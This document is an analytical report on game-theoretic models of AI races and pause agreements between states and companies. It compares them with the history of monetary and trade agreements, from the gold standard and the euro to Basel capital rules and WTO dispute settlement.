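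In all four tables, racing remains the best reply to a rival that races (a payoff of 1 against 0, or 2 against 0 in the first table). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a government that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow.

### Restraint without an agreement

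A race takes years, and each side can adjust its speed as it watches the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, slower than full speed. When the more advanced company moves beyond what that knowledge can make safe, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

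The companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high they keep to a safe pace even without a treaty or a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium. A safe pace is also easier to sustain when safety research is faster and when companies care more about future profits.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that racing would make both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI does in a race. Slowing AI development to match would reduce profit growth by about 5 percentage points a year. The companies would do at least as well by both slowing down as by both racing only if racing carried a risk equivalent to at least about a 5% chance of disaster each year. The companies count only their own lost profits, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives would accept restraint at a lower risk.

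Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide what they have built. In one version of the model, a company's progress stays secret until it deploys the system. The longer the progress stays secret, the larger the lead the company can build before its rival responds.

In this model, restraint means advancing as fast as safety allows. An agreement based on this kind of restraint would need a limit that rose as safety research progressed, and governments would have to agree on how to measure that progress.

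### What a secret violation would gain

Even a state that benefits from an agreement may gain more by breaking it in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this risk for agreements that rely on chips with a built-in processor that can report or restrict how owners use them.

In this model, a kept agreement has a value of 1, and a violation starts an unrestricted race. Let V be the value of winning that race, d the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and q the violator's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth V × (1 − d) × q, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. With V = 1.5 and d = 10%, a government gains by cheating only if q is above about 74%. If V is 2 and d is unchanged, the threshold is about 56%.

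Under this condition, with V and d fixed, the best agreement is the one that adds least to a violator's chance of winning, even if another would block more violations. Chips that only report their activity leave cheating possible, but the other side can respond quickly, and the violator's chance of winning stays close to 50%. Cheating is much harder if the chips enforce the rules, but a state that found a way around the restrictions could build a large lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

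If an agreement based on reporting collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Aarne and Petrie note, though, that fear of such a race might discourage cheating.

They suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join an agreement. But with their own example figures it would refuse, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. It would join only if the risk of catastrophe were about 17% rather than 10%, or if the weaker state offered concessions. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. If a government would rather lose to a rival than see humanity lose control of AI, racing is less bad than the formula implies and the agreement is less stable.

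### Why growing compute weakens a pause

A pause in training doesn't necessarily stop anyone from buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why this matters, using a model in which a leader and a follower six months behind both agree to pause. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but that learning slows as the gap closes. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would catch up in 12 months, so the leader would have that long to discover the violation and restart.

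Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries is the same.

In the model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2, but one caught in time gets 1.0 because the other resumes racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. As the time available for detection shrinks, inspectors have to work more intensively to maintain that chance. Each country pays for the inspections, and eventually the expense cancels out everything it gains from cooperating.

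| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed (per month) | Value of cooperating after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement lasts about 19 months, after which cooperating is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to almost 32 months, and a verified commitment by both countries to do the same safety research extends it to between 25 and 26 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only about 11 months.

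More evenly matched countries have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of inspections, those two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start, but they could if inspections cost half as much.

Gan takes the growth of compute as given. The same reasoning implies that an agreement would stay stable for longer if it limited the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. If it limited only training runs, both sides would keep accumulating the compute needed to break it.

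In this model, a more dangerous race doesn't always make an agreement more stable. If a race would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep pausing than resume racing after it catches the other side cheating, so its threat to resume isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk and makes the threat credible, and the agreement can work between about months 6 and 10. With a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only a few days. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, by contrast, more danger always makes an agreement more stable, because they assume that the other side will race once it detects a violation.

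These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they assume that overtaking the leader temporarily is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

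### The case for winning the race

Supporters of racing reject several of these assumptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world depends on who gets it. On this view, domination by an authoritarian rival would be comparable to a catastrophe, so a government that holds back also takes a grave risk.

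Supporters of racing also think it need not make AI much less safe, for reasons that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise and then dispute. They argue that researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems when they have such systems to study, and that advanced AI could do much of the safety research itself. Slowing down would then delay the safety work as well as the danger, and postpone medical and economic benefits. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

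Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the cost needed for a state to pause when its rival also pauses would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9 if racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%.

Gan's simulation also gives some support to the idea that a leader could win safely by using its lead to slow down. The chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But this assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. If the follower keeps going until it finishes, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

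Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a lead may be hard to keep because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They also argue that testing a system for danger is of little use if a government feels unable to stop when the test goes badly.

### Assumed payoffs and divided governments

None of these models uses measured payoffs. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is sensitive to the value of winning. The models are therefore more useful for showing what a government would have to believe to accept a limit than for predicting whether any government will accept one. Gan's model also counts only the monetary cost of inspections, whereas a real government might worry more about what foreign inspectors would learn.

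Models of a race between states treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also has to win elections, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interests. Companies do most of the training, and a company that would lose its market under a pause may lobby against an agreement that would benefit the country as a whole.

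Views also change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 he called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him.

Most of the models assume that both sides see the same risk, but experts disagree about how large it is. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which the typical estimate of the chance of human extinction is around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. In the invented example at the start, a state is no longer tempted to race alone once the risk reaches 10%, so experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

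Suppose in that example one government believes the risk from racing is 5% and the other believes it is 15%. The first would race even if it were sure the second would hold back. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but racing is its best response to a rival that races, so both race. The first government would hold back only if it came to believe the risk was higher, or if the agreement included penalties or concessions large enough to outweigh what it expected to gain from racing.

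## Monetary agreements from the gold standard to the euro

Monetary agreements offer firmer evidence than models with assumed payoffs, because economists can observe what governments gave up and what happened to output and jobs afterwards. Since the 1870s many governments have promised to hold their currency at a fixed price in gold or in another country's money. To keep that promise, they have often had to give up control of interest rates, one of their main tools against recession and inflation.

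### The trilemma

A state can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital across its borders and an independent monetary policy, but not all three. Economists call this the trilemma.

In this invented example, a small country has fixed its currency to a larger neighbour's and lets investors move money freely. Interest rates are 5% in both countries. The small country falls into recession, and its central bank cuts the rate to 3% to encourage borrowing. Investors can now earn two percentage points more in the larger country, at no risk as long as the exchange rate holds, so they sell the small country's currency. To stop its price from falling, the central bank has to buy what they sell with its reserves of foreign money. If it has 40 billion and loses 2 billion a day, the reserves will last only 20 days, so it has to raise the rate back to 5%.

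Now suppose the neighbour is booming and raises its rate to 8%. The small country has to match it despite its recession. If investors also see a 20% chance that the small country will devalue by 10% within three months, they expect to lose 2% a quarter by holding its currency, or about 8% a year. The central bank then has to offer them about 16%. A rate that high deepens the recession, which makes a devaluation even more likely.

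The neighbour's central bank in effect sets the country's interest rate unless the government lets the currency fall or forbids investors to move their money abroad.

Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2004), in *The Trilemma in History*, compared interest rates across countries over more than 130 years and found that the constraint largely held. But some economists argue that governments with floating currencies have less freedom than the trilemma implies, and others argue that central banks on the gold standard had more. Most governments choose something in between, such as a loosely managed exchange rate with a few restrictions on capital.

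### The gold standard and the exits of the 1930s

The classical gold standard, which began in the 1870s, was not based on a treaty. Each government promised under its own law to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. This gave its traders stable prices and earned it a good reputation with foreign lenders. Markets enforced the promise, since a central bank that kept interest rates too low lost gold. The system broke down in 1914, when governments at war stopped honouring the promise.

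Several governments restored the gold standard in the 1920s, but by then many more people could vote, and they expected their governments to do something about unemployment. To do so with monetary policy, governments had to give up either the fixed exchange rate or the free movement of capital. Obstfeld and colleagues, in *Monetary Sovereignty, Exchange Rates, and Capital Controls* (2004), found strong support for this trilemma in data from these years, which fits that account.

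Britain left the gold standard in September 1931 after a financial crisis, and the Scandinavian countries soon followed. Belgium stayed on it until 1935, and France and the Netherlands until 1936. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935 and found that those that devalued more recovered better. By their formula, a country that cut its currency's gold value by 41%, as Britain did, would have had industrial output about 13% above its 1929 level by 1935, while one that had not devalued would have been about 15% below it. Devaluation lowered wages relative to prices, helped exporters and allowed central banks to cut interest rates.

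Ten countries make a small sample, and the exchange rate accounts for only a little over half of the variation between them. But Eichengreen and Sachs give good reasons to doubt that recovery caused devaluation. The devaluation came first in every case, and the fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth can't have forced them off the gold standard.

More surprisingly, they trace the decision to stay on gold to earlier inflation. Countries that had suffered high inflation in the early 1920s defended their gold price most stubbornly, regardless of the effect on output. France had gone through repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926, and neither its public nor its officials would consider devaluing before 1936. Britain had avoided such crises and gave up gold with little regret.

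Countries that left gold and devalued hurt those that stayed by drawing gold away from them. But Eichengreen and Sachs argue that all would have recovered sooner if they had devalued together and expanded their money supplies. On this view, the problem was that governments left one at a time and without a plan. Countries that stayed also broke other commitments in order to remain on gold. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, found that these countries used tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than those that left.

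### Bretton Woods, 1944 to 1971

In 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a system of stable exchange rates that would not force governments to deepen a recession. Members tied their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce. Governments gave up the right to devalue whenever they liked, but they kept much of their control over interest rates because the agreement allowed them to restrict capital movements.

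These restrictions had to be broad to work. Klein and Shambaugh, writing on the economics site VoxEU, report that broad, long-standing controls give a country with a fixed exchange rate extra monetary freedom, but temporary, narrowly targeted ones do not. Many countries had broad controls in the 1950s.

The agreement also had an escape clause. A member in "fundamental disequilibrium", which the text left undefined, could change its exchange rate with the consent of the new International Monetary Fund (IMF). Britain devalued in 1949 and again in 1967. The Fund could refuse loans to a member that ignored it, as it did to France after 1948, which was a serious penalty for a country short of dollars.

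Losing access to IMF loans was no penalty for the United States, which did not need them. By the 1960s foreigners held more dollars than the American gold stock could cover, and investors were finding ways around capital controls. To defend the gold price, Washington would have had to raise interest rates or cut spending with unemployment near 6% and an election due in 1972. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped selling gold, without consulting the IMF, and put a 10% surcharge on imports to make other governments raise the value of their currencies. An attempt to restore fixed rates had failed by March 1973. As the most powerful member, the United States had the least to fear from leaving, and the others could not keep the system going without it. An AI agreement that depended on American chips and consent would have the same weakness.

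### The Plaza and Louvre accords

The largest economies then let their currencies float, which gave them back control of their monetary policy, but the economies still affected each other. In September 1985, at the Plaza Hotel in New York, the finance ministers of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain agreed to push down the dollar. American manufacturers were losing sales abroad, and Congress was threatening tariffs, so the other four had a reason to help. In February 1987 the same countries and Canada agreed at the Louvre in Paris to hold the dollar roughly where it was.

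Governments gave up little in the Plaza and Louvre agreements. They promised to buy and sell currencies together and made vague pledges about their budgets, with no penalty for breaking them. The dollar fell after the Plaza meeting, but it had been falling since early 1985. The Louvre agreement came under strain within months. In October 1987 the US Treasury secretary publicly criticised West Germany for raising interest rates, stock markets crashed, and the United States let the dollar drop rather than raise its own rates to support it.

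Estimates made a year before the Plaza meeting suggest why governments offered so little. Oudiz and Sachs (1984), in *Macroeconomic Policy Coordination among the Industrial Economies*, assumed that each government was already choosing the interest rates and budget that suited it best, given what the others were doing. They inferred from those choices how much each government cared about output, inflation and its external balance. They then used two economic models, one from the US Federal Reserve and one from Japan's Economic Planning Agency, to calculate which policies the three largest economies would choose if they bargained over them. They expressed the gains from bargaining as a percentage of national output in each year from 1984 to 1986.

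| Country | Gain in the Federal Reserve's model | Gain in the Japanese agency's model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| West Germany | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| Japan | 0.99% | 0.37% |

The gains are small because the three economies traded little with each other relative to their size. American exports to the whole European Community were 1.6% of American output in 1982. Oudiz and Sachs think the gains would be at least twice as large if the rest of the Community followed West Germany's policy. But each government would be tempted to depart from the joint plan once the others had carried out their part. Coordination can even do harm if the governments are short-sighted, as Oudiz and Sachs show in *International Policy Coordination in Dynamic Macroeconomic Models*.

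A government that gains a fraction of a percent of output from an agreement loses almost nothing by letting it lapse. The comparison with AI fails on this point if governments believe a limit on training would prevent a catastrophe, since they would then have far more to lose.

### The European Monetary System and Britain's exit

Western European countries, which traded with each other much more, went further. Under the European Monetary System of 1979, most participating governments kept their currencies within 2.25% of agreed rates. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had the best record on inflation, so in practice the others followed its interest rates, partly to commit themselves to keeping inflation low.

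The commitment was loose at first. France and Italy restricted capital movements, and ministers had adjusted the agreed exchange rates eleven times by January 1987. By 1990 the main restrictions were gone and ministers had almost stopped adjusting the rates, so a member that wanted to keep its exchange rate had to accept German interest rates.

Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990, when its inflation was around 10% and the government hoped membership would bring it down. Germany had just reunified, and the Bundesbank was raising interest rates to contain the inflation that followed. Britain meanwhile fell into recession. On 16 September 1992, with British unemployment close to 10%, investors sold pounds heavily. The government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced 15% for the next day, while the Bank of England spent billions from its reserves.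 Investors did not believe that a government would keep rates at 15% in a recession, and they kept selling. That evening Britain suspended its membership. By January 1993 its interest rate was 6%, and the economy was recovering.

No other member punished Britain, which stayed in the European Community and kept its access to the common market. Britain had also been able to expect less support than the rules suggested. They required central banks to spend whatever was needed to defend a currency at its limit, but the German government had assured the Bundesbank in 1978 that it could stop if German price stability was at risk. In August 1993, after further attacks on the French franc and other currencies, ministers widened the permitted range to 15% on either side, which left little of the original constraint.

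### The euro

Eleven states adopted the euro in January 1999. They handed all national monetary policy to the European Central Bank, which sets one interest rate for all of them. In one respect France and Italy gained control, because they had been following German rates and now had a vote on the shared rate. Countries with a history of inflation could also borrow at close to German rates. Germany had more to lose, and it insisted on an independent central bank and on limits on government borrowing.

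Those limits show how much enforcement depends on who decides whether to penalize a violation. A member's annual deficit was not supposed to exceed 3% of its output, and a persistent offender could be fined up to 0.5% of output. But the member states' finance ministers had to approve each step toward a fine. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the European Commission recommended moving them closer to a fine. Each country could vote on the other's case. The ministers did not reach the required majority and put the procedure on hold. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 but did not order the ministers to impose any measures, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

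The monetary side needed no such vote, because a euro member no longer has its own currency and so can't set its own interest rate.

Greece's experience in 2015 shows how strongly the euro binds its members. The Greek economy had shrunk by about a quarter since 2008, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and the country depended on loans from other euro states and the IMF that required deep spending cuts. In January voters elected a government that promised to end the cuts. Talks with the lenders broke down in June, the European Central Bank stopped increasing its emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms. Eight days later the government accepted a similar programme, because the likely alternative was to leave the euro.

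Britain still had its own currency in 1992, so it could leave the exchange-rate system with an announcement. To leave the euro, Greece would have had to create a currency, print the notes and convert bank accounts, wages and contracts, which would have taken months. Depositors who expected their euros to be converted into a weaker currency would have moved them abroad first, so a government could hardly discuss the plan in public without starting a run on its banks. Greek public debt was also about 180% of annual output, and most of it was owed in euros to other governments and official lenders. If a new currency had lost 40% of its value against the euro, that debt would have risen to about 300% of output unless the creditors wrote some of it off. The EU treaties also contain a procedure for leaving the Union but none for leaving only the euro.

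### The Basel rules on bank capital

Banking regulators have coordinated widely without a treaty. In 1988 a committee of central bankers and supervisors from the largest rich economies met in Basel and set a minimum for bank capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that lends $100 million to ordinary companies needs at least $8 million of capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Although the Basel Accord was only a pledge, virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted it, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. In a 1994 survey of 129 countries, 92% reported having Basel-style rules, though having a rule doesn't show how strictly a country applied it.

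The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, attributes the accord to shared interests. Regulators feared that banks' capital was shrinking as their risks grew, and they wanted to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the rest. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this explanation and argue that American politicians responded to a domestic problem by using the accord to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their account, the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its market power to rule out the status quo.

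The political scientist Beth Simmons agrees that joint gains are a poor explanation but puts more weight on markets than on threats. In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001), she argues that the United States and Britain first agreed on a standard between themselves. Because they dominated world finance, banks from countries with weaker rules then looked like riskier partners. Other regulators copied the standard to protect their banks' reputations, though some may have preferred that it had never existed.

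Of the two critical accounts, Oatley and Nabors mainly explain how the accord began, while Simmons is more useful for explaining why countries that had no part in the negotiations copied it. Neither account rules out that many of these countries also gained from having safer banks.

The United States has since been slow to carry out rules it helped to write. The committee finished the last part of Basel III, its latest set of rules, in 2017. American agencies proposed a version in 2023, and Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes their proposals of March 2026 as a second full attempt. These would lower the core capital required of the largest banks by 4.8%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The committee has reviewed its members' compliance since 2012, but it can only publish its findings.

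Simmons contrasts bank capital rules with money laundering rules, where the United States was just as dominant but other countries had an incentive not to follow it. When other countries require banks to report suspicious deposits, a country that protects secrecy attracts more customers, so few copied the American rules willingly. The United States and its partners set up an international task force in 1989 to review countries' laws and publicly name the uncooperative ones, but the results were still patchy by 2001. A cap on AI training looks more like this case than like bank capital, since a country outside the cap could attract the developers and data centres that members turn away.

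### When governments yielded and when they left

Governments gave up the most where investors or trading partners rewarded them for it. Euro members with weak reputations got cheaper credit, and countries that adopted the Basel rules preserved their banks' access to New York and London. Governments gained little from the Plaza and Louvre accords and conceded little. Britain abandoned its currency pegs in 1931 and 1992, and the United States did the same in 1971, when keeping them would have meant raising interest rates while unemployment was already a problem.

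Domestic hardship doesn't explain every government's decision, though. France stayed on gold until 1936 because it feared inflation more than stagnation, and Greece stayed in the euro because leaving looked worse. These cases also can't show how often a reluctant state would accept similar terms, because they are few and famous, and governments chose to enter each agreement.

A government that capped AI training could not expect cheaper loans in return. The closest thing to market access would be access to chips, which the United States and its allies could reserve for countries that join the agreement. That would attract countries that can't make their own chips, but it would appeal less to China as its chip industry improves.

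Fixed exchange rates were also easier to monitor and enforce than a cap on training would be. Anyone could see at once whether a currency was holding its rate, and investors who doubted a government punished it within hours by selling its currency. A forbidden training run could stay hidden for months, and investors would probably reward the company behind it.

If members kept their own chips, leaving the agreement would be about as easy as abandoning a fixed exchange rate. A government could announce its exit and start a larger training run as soon as its engineers were ready. Leaving would be closer to leaving the euro only if members had handed over the means of training, for example by placing their largest data centres under joint control. Few governments would accept that unless they already trusted the others to stay.

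## Trade agreements from the GATT to the WTO's blocked appeals court

Governments have had to create their own courts and penalties to enforce trade agreements, because investors don't enforce them the way they enforced fixed exchange rates. A government that raises a tariff it had promised to keep low pleases the industry it protects, and most of the companies it hurts are abroad. Governments began doing this in 1948 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and have worked since 1995 through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members.

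### Tariff ceilings and the exchange of concessions

Each WTO member lists the highest tariff it may charge on particular products, known as a tariff binding. A country that has bound its tariff on cars at 10% may charge 4% and later go back up to 10%, but not to 11%. India's bindings average about 50%, roughly three times the tariffs it charges. American bindings average about 3.4%, and for decades the United States charged close to that. India has therefore kept far more freedom to raise tariffs under the same treaty.

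Governments exchange bindings, a practice known as reciprocity. If one country exports wheat and another exports machinery, each can lower its tariff on the other's product. The wheat farmers then have a reason to campaign for the deal, which helps their government overcome the objections of its own machinery makers. A cap on AI training would have less support of this kind, because an AI company that might like to see its foreign rivals capped would be restricted too.

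Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a member that lowers a tariff for one member must lower it for all of them, unless an exception applies, such as the one for broad free-trade agreements. Small countries therefore benefit from bargains between large ones. The US government now objects to this rule. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) argues that the rule forces members to seek identical terms with everyone, so they usually agree on nothing.

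A member can also raise a tariff binding permanently, but it must first offer compensation to the product's main exporters. If they reject the offer, the member can still raise the binding, and the exporters may then withdraw concessions of similar value.

### How the losing side lost its veto

Under the GATT, a panel of experts heard each dispute, but its ruling took effect only if all the members accepted it, including the loser. Losing governments often accepted rulings anyway, but the United States and the European Community both blocked some.

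Since 1995 a WTO ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A similar rule applies to setting up a panel, so a defendant can only delay a case. In November 2026, for example, the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States can't stop the panel alone.

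Because rulings were now adopted almost automatically, governments created an appeals court, the Appellate Body, to protect themselves against bad ones. It had seven members, three of whom heard each case. The United States had pressed for a stronger system because other governments had blocked rulings in its favour. Those governments wanted to stop the United States from deciding for itself that a partner had traded unfairly and imposing tariffs under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. The new rules required member governments to take such complaints to the WTO.

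### The American steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush announced three-year tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel. He used a safeguard, a temporary barrier that WTO rules allow when an unforeseen surge of imports seriously harms a domestic industry. The European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO then) complained within days, and seven other members brought their own cases. USTR's *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* gives the dates.

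| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2002 | The European Communities ask for consultations, the compulsory first stage |
| 20 March 2002 | The tariffs take effect |
| 3 June 2002 | The European Communities ask for a panel |
| 25 July 2002 | The WTO's director-general completes the choice of panellists |
| 11 July 2003 | The panel finds that all the tariffs break the rules |
| 11 August 2003 | The United States appeals |
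| 10 November 2003 | The Appellate Body upholds the panel's conclusion on all ten measures |
| 4 December 2003 | Bush ends the tariffs |
| 10 December 2003 | WTO members adopt the rulings |

The panel found that the United States had failed to meet at least one requirement for a safeguard, such as showing that imports had risen or that the rise was linked to the industry's troubles. American officials had also counted steel from countries such as Canada and Mexico when measuring the harm, but exempted those countries from the tariffs.

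The EU had meanwhile drawn up a list of American exports, worth about $2.2 billion a year, that it planned to tax from mid-December 2003. The list included orange juice from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. Members normally can't retaliate against a safeguard during its first three years if it follows the rules and responds to an absolute rise in imports. The ruling removed that protection, and Bush withdrew the tariffs before the EU could act.

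The timing suggests that the threat mattered, but Bush also faced other pressure. American manufacturers that bought steel had complained about higher prices, and Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose. The United States also paid nothing for the 20 months in which the tariffs were in force. A training run takes a few months, so a court as slow as the WTO's would rule on a forbidden run long after the developer had finished the model.

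### Why retaliation is capped

A member that wins a case may retaliate only if the loser fails to comply by a deadline, and only up to the value of the trade lost after that deadline. If an illegal tariff continues to deprive a country of $50 million in exports a year, that country may block about $50 million of the offender's exports a year.

Uncertainty makes escape clauses attractive to governments, and it also gave them a reason to want modest penalties. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes a model by George Downs and David Rocke in which each government prefers weak punishments because its own industries may one day push it to break the rules. The cap on penalties also limits escalation, since neither side may answer a small violation with a trade war.

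A rich WTO member can keep an illegal policy and accept retaliation. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and, from 1999, accepted American duties on about $117 million of its exports a year.

The cap leaves small countries with little to threaten. In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. It asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed it $21 million. Taxing American imports would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights and patents instead. It received final permission in 2013 but still wasn't using it years later. Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the EU by about $200 million a year in a dispute over bananas, and it didn't use that right either.

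Penalties of this kind would work poorly in an AI agreement. Nobody could measure the danger of a forbidden training run in lost exports, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from the run would accept almost any tariff. Small states also could not deter a large one unless they controlled something it needed. The Netherlands does, because ASML is based there, but few others do.

### The national security exception

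Safeguards let a government escape its commitments for a limited time and under conditions that a panel can check. The GATT's Article XXI is broader because it lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* lists the three situations named in Article XXI: action relating to nuclear materials, action relating to trade in arms and military supplies, and action taken during a war or other emergency in international relations. Article XXI doesn't settle who decides whether one of those situations exists.

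For decades governments mostly avoided testing the security exception in court. A panel first ruled on it in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on goods from Ukraine crossing Russia by road and rail. It held that a government has wide freedom to judge what its security requires, but that a panel can decide whether there is a war or an emergency. The panel found that there was one and let Russia keep the restrictions. The United States, a third party in the case, had argued that panels couldn't review security claims at all.

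In December 2022 panels applied similar reasoning to complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about American tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. President Trump had imposed the tariffs in 2018 on grounds of national security. Third World Network reported that the panels found no war or emergency that could justify them. Another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China.

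The United States rejected the rulings. In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023), its ambassador said it would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". She argued that the panels' test would stop a state from acting until a crisis had done its damage. This objection is serious because deterrence has to come before a war. But if each government is the only judge of its own claim, it can describe any tariff as a security measure. Johnson notes that the Biden administration had used the metal tariffs to get the EU and others to accept quotas, which makes the tariffs look more like ordinary trade policy.

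In March 2026 the United States proposed that a panel should only record that a member had invoked the security exception. The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but it also stressed that an injured member could seek "rebalancing", which would let it recover some of what it had lost without requiring the other side to defend its security decision. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the March proposal doesn't make clear whether this remedy is still available.

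A clause like this could make a cap on AI training ineffective, because almost every reason for breaking the cap would be a security reason. Rebalancing would not help much, because if one state invoked the clause and started a larger training run, its rival would most obviously rebalance by starting one too.

### China's complaint about chips

On 12 December 2022, three days after the rulings on metals, China asked for consultations over the US restrictions on chip exports (case DS615). China argues that the restrictions violate the rules on equal treatment of members, publication of regulations and bans on exports, as well as agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its industry's 26% share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply to Taiwan, USTR reserved the US position that the WTO cannot review matters of national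 security.

USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending, with no panel and no filings after February 2023. China may see little point in going further, since the United States could appeal any ruling to a court that no longer functions.

The chip case also matters for how states might enforce an AI agreement. If the agreement's members refused to sell chips to countries outside it, those countries could bring the same complaint as China, unless the security exception covered the refusal. The American reading of the exception would make the refusal easy to defend, but it would also let any WTO member abandon its trade commitments by citing security.

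### How the United States stopped the Appellate Body

The 1995 reform ended the losing country's power to veto a ruling, but any member could still block the appointment of judges, which requires consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. Two judges' terms ended in December 2019, leaving only one, so the court could no longer hear new appeals.

The United States complains that the Appellate Body's judges created obligations that governments had never accepted. In October 2026 it told WTO members that it had found 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. It may object more to how the Appellate Body read the treaties than to being judged. In 2023 it praised arbitrators in a dispute over frozen fries for accepting that some rules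 on unfairly cheap imports can have more than one permissible reading.

A losing member can now appeal and leave the case undecided indefinitely, which in practice restores the loser's veto. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The United States appealed this way against the rulings on its metal tariffs, and Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals in all.

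In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. According to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the arrangement has 61 participants and has settled two appeals. The small number of appeals understates its effect, because participants have also promised not to block rulings against them by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the cases. But the United States has not joined, so the arrangement replaces the Appellate Body only among governments that were willing to accept binding rulings.

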